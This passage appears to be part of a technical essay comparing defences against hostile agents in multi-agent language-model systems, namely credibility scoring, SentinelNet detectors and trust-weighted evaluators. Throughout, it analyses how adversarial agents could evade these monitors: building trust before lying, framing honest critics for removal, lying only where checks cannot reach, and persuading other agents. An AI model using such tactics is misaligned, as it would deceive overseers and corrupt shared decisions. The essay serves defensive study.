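Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, gave every agent a credibility score that starts at 0.5 and changes after each question:

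new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a misleading team answer to 1 for a good one. The contribution is the agent's share in producing that answer, and η controls how fast scores change. When agents discuss the question, a language-model judge reads the log and estimates each agent's contribution. A coordinating model receives the scores when it combines the agents' answers.

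In teams with two honest agents and three adversaries, this improved accuracy in nearly every combination of model, test and layout. With Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), for example, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 75.5%. On a set of mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy stayed close to 31% with anywhere from one to four adversaries among the five agents, while unweighted methods never exceeded 24%.

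A simple majority vote did better than credibility scoring on GSM8K, though, despite the hostile majority. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that judges make more mistakes when tracing contributions through mathematical reasoning, which corrupts the scores. Majority voting could succeed only because some adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion. These adversaries were small models instructed to mislead, and more determined ones would be less likely to switch.

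The method moves most of the trust from the critics to the judge. When Llama 3.2 3B replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. On 50 programming problems, even GPT-4o mini graded poorly, and after the discussion the weighted team did no better than a single agent. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a pipeline needs a much stronger judge, it may be simpler to have the judge do the task itself. An adversary could also target the judge with false explanations, which have fooled other judges.

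An adversary can earn a good score before it attacks. Suppose η × contribution is 0.02 for each agent. An agent that helps the team earn a perfect reward on 35 easy questions doubles its score from 0.5 to 1. If it then helps produce one disastrous answer, such as approving a package that reaches every customer, its score falls only to 0.98, the same drop as for a wrong answer to a school problem. An operator could weight rewards by what is at stake, or require fresh evidence for important decisions whatever the agent's score.

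### A detector in every agent

*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each protected agent its own detector, so the system doesn't rely on a central judge after deployment. The detector is a small language model that scores every message for accuracy and quality. To train it, Feng and Pan generated debates under three kinds of attack, used the known answers to label responses as good or bad, and taught the detector to score the good ones higher. In each round, the protected agent ranks the other agents by score and ignores the lowest-ranked ones for the rest of the debate.

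The tests used five honest agents and three adversaries, and included three further attacks the detector had never seen. Against the strongest attacks, the group's accuracy reached 83% to 88% by the third round, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack. In the detailed comparison, the detector told honest agents from adversaries with 85.9% to 92.1% accuracy, wrongly flagging 8% to 13% of honest agents and missing 9% to 14% of adversaries. These results are weaker than the abstract's description of detection as near-perfect, close to 100% within two rounds.

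The ranking rule can remove honest agents even when no agent is hostile. Some agent always has the lowest score, so if the system removes one agent per round, a debate among eight honest agents would lose three of them in three rounds unless they agreed sooner. An adversary can also use the rule against an honest critic. If the adversary's message looks better than the worst honest message, the detector removes the honest agent that wrote the worst one.

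Past good behaviour helps an adversary less here than under credibility scoring, because the detector scores each round's messages afresh. But an adversary that avoids early elimination can still wait to lie until the round that matters. Feng and Pan argue that the detector would catch attackers who imitate good responses, distort the facts gradually or work together, but they present no experiments on such attackers. The insider from *Persuasion from Within*, which learned to sound convincing to a particular group, would be a much harder test.

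Training the detector also requires knowing the right answers, which are easy to establish for school mathematics but much harder for a claim that an obscure date library has a newly discovered flaw.

### What a trusted check can guarantee

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study systems that learn from several evaluators' scores. They prove that a system which learns successfully from the average score will keep choosing the wrong action if the average favours it, and that more of the same feedback doesn't help. In their method, the system occasionally makes a trusted check of its own, such as whether an action broke a safety rule. It then compares each evaluator's score y with the check's value z and updates the evaluator's weight w:

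w ← w × exp(−η × |y − z|)

Suppose four of five evaluators are biased and η is 0.5. The biased evaluators' scores differ from the check by 4 points on average, while the honest evaluator's differ by 1. The biased group's share of the total weight falls from 80% to 47% after one check, 17% after two and 4% after three. The majority loses its influence because the system compares evaluators with the check rather than with one another.

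The main theorem limits how biased an evaluator can be without losing influence. Let σ be the average size of the check's own error and δ the average distance between the adversary's scores and the truth. The check has no bias of its own, so its errors don't consistently favour either side. An honest evaluator reports the truth, so its average distance from the check is σ. The adversary's distance from the check is at least δ − σ, because the check's error can hide only part of the lie. To keep up with the honest evaluator, the adversary therefore needs

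δ − σ ≤ σ, which means δ ≤ 2σ

An adversary with a larger bias loses its weight exponentially as the checks accumulate. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that a surviving adversary must be nearly truthful, but whether that is truthful enough depends on how accurate the check is and how close the decision is. For example, the rating service gives 6 to patches with the old date library and 8 to comparable patches with the new package. If the fair score is 8 for both and the check is typically off by 1 point, the service's bias on the old library is exactly 2σ. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the service will be exposed, although a 2-point gap is enough to change which package the coder prefers.

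Honest evaluators also make mistakes, which gives an adversary more room. If those mistakes add at most τ to the evaluators' distance from the check, the limit rises to 2σ + τ by the same reasoning.

An adversary could earn trust by being accurate where the system can check and lying where it can't. A security service might correctly report every flaw in the public database, then give the date library a low score for a supposed flaw that no database lists. Random checks prevent this only if they can cover any claim. Rare checks also take longer to work. If the system checks one score in fifty, the three checks in the example above would take about 150 scores, and an adversary that had previously behaved well could do a lot of damage in that time.

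In simulations, the method worked when 80% of the evaluators were biased. The tests used a grid with hazards, a hopping robot and a simple choice between ten actions, but no language-model critics. Taking the median score failed in the grid, and a standard method for estimating reliability from agreement failed once most evaluators were biased. When all the evaluators were biased, the trusted check could reveal the bias, but there were no unbiased scores to learn from.

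Credibility scoring and evaluator weighting worked in tests where most agents were hostile. SentinelNet's tests always had an honest majority, and Feng and Pan treat a hostile majority as outside the usual assumptions. All three methods need some kind of trusted reference.

| Method | Trusted reference | How an adversary could gain influence |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility scoring | A judge that grades the team's answer and each agent's part in it | Do well on easy questions and lie on an important one |
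| SentinelNet | Correct answers to the training questions | Write messages that score higher than an honest agent's |
| Evaluator weighting | An unbiased check that the system can make for itself | Be accurate where the check applies and lie elsewhere |

### Critics from different providers

Running critics on different models is a simpler way to make their mistakes more independent, so that one weakness doesn't affect every critic at once. But models from different companies may be less different than they look. Reid and colleagues cite a 60% overlap in wrong answers. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, two independent models that were both wrong would choose the same one only a third of the time.

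The 60% figure describes which wrong answer the models choose, not how often they are wrong together. How often they are wrong together matters more when critics vote to accept or reject a patch, because two critics that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree. An operator would need to measure this rate on the kind of work the critics review.

Models differ in how easily an insider can mislead them. *Persuasion from Within* took the insider that had practised on an imitation of Qwen3.5-9B and put it among agents running on other models, in the game where agents try to agree on a position. The share of groups that agreed fell from 95.5% to 20.7% with Qwen2.5 32B and from 92.1% to 28.8% with Mistral Small 24B. With Gemma 3 12B, it fell only from 94.1% to 75.3%, about the same as with an insider that hadn't practised. A critic running on a resistant model might therefore resist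 an insider that misleads the others. But the debates didn't include groups that mixed models, and in Jamshidi's tests a mixed group amplified errors slightly more than a group running only on DeepSeek.

Using different models as reviewers also doesn't help much if they all read the same bogus notice. If each reviewer had to use a different source, such as a vulnerability database, the library's code or a scanner the operator runs, the adversary would have to corrupt more than one source.

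A team could measure the benefit by having two reviewers, one from the coder's own provider and one from another, judge the same 20 turns of the coder's work. Pairing makes good use of a small sample because both reviewers face equally hard cases. But only the turns where one reviewer is right and the other is wrong show which is better. If there are five such turns and the outside reviewer is right in all of them, equally good reviewers would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, about 6% of the time. With six out of six, the figure is about 3%. So with fewer than six such turns, the pilot can't meet the usual 5% standard for a real difference.

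Even a reviewer that made no mistakes in 20 independent turns could have a true error rate as high as 14%. If the turns came from only two or three conversations, they would provide even less evidence, since one misunderstanding could affect several turns in a row.

A pilot of this size can still show whether the two providers' systems work together, how long the second review takes, how much it costs, and what kinds of mistakes it catches. It could also reveal a very large difference between the reviewers. The team would have to include manipulated turns to learn anything about an adversary. Even then, an attacker who had studied both reviewers might find a claim that neither checks.
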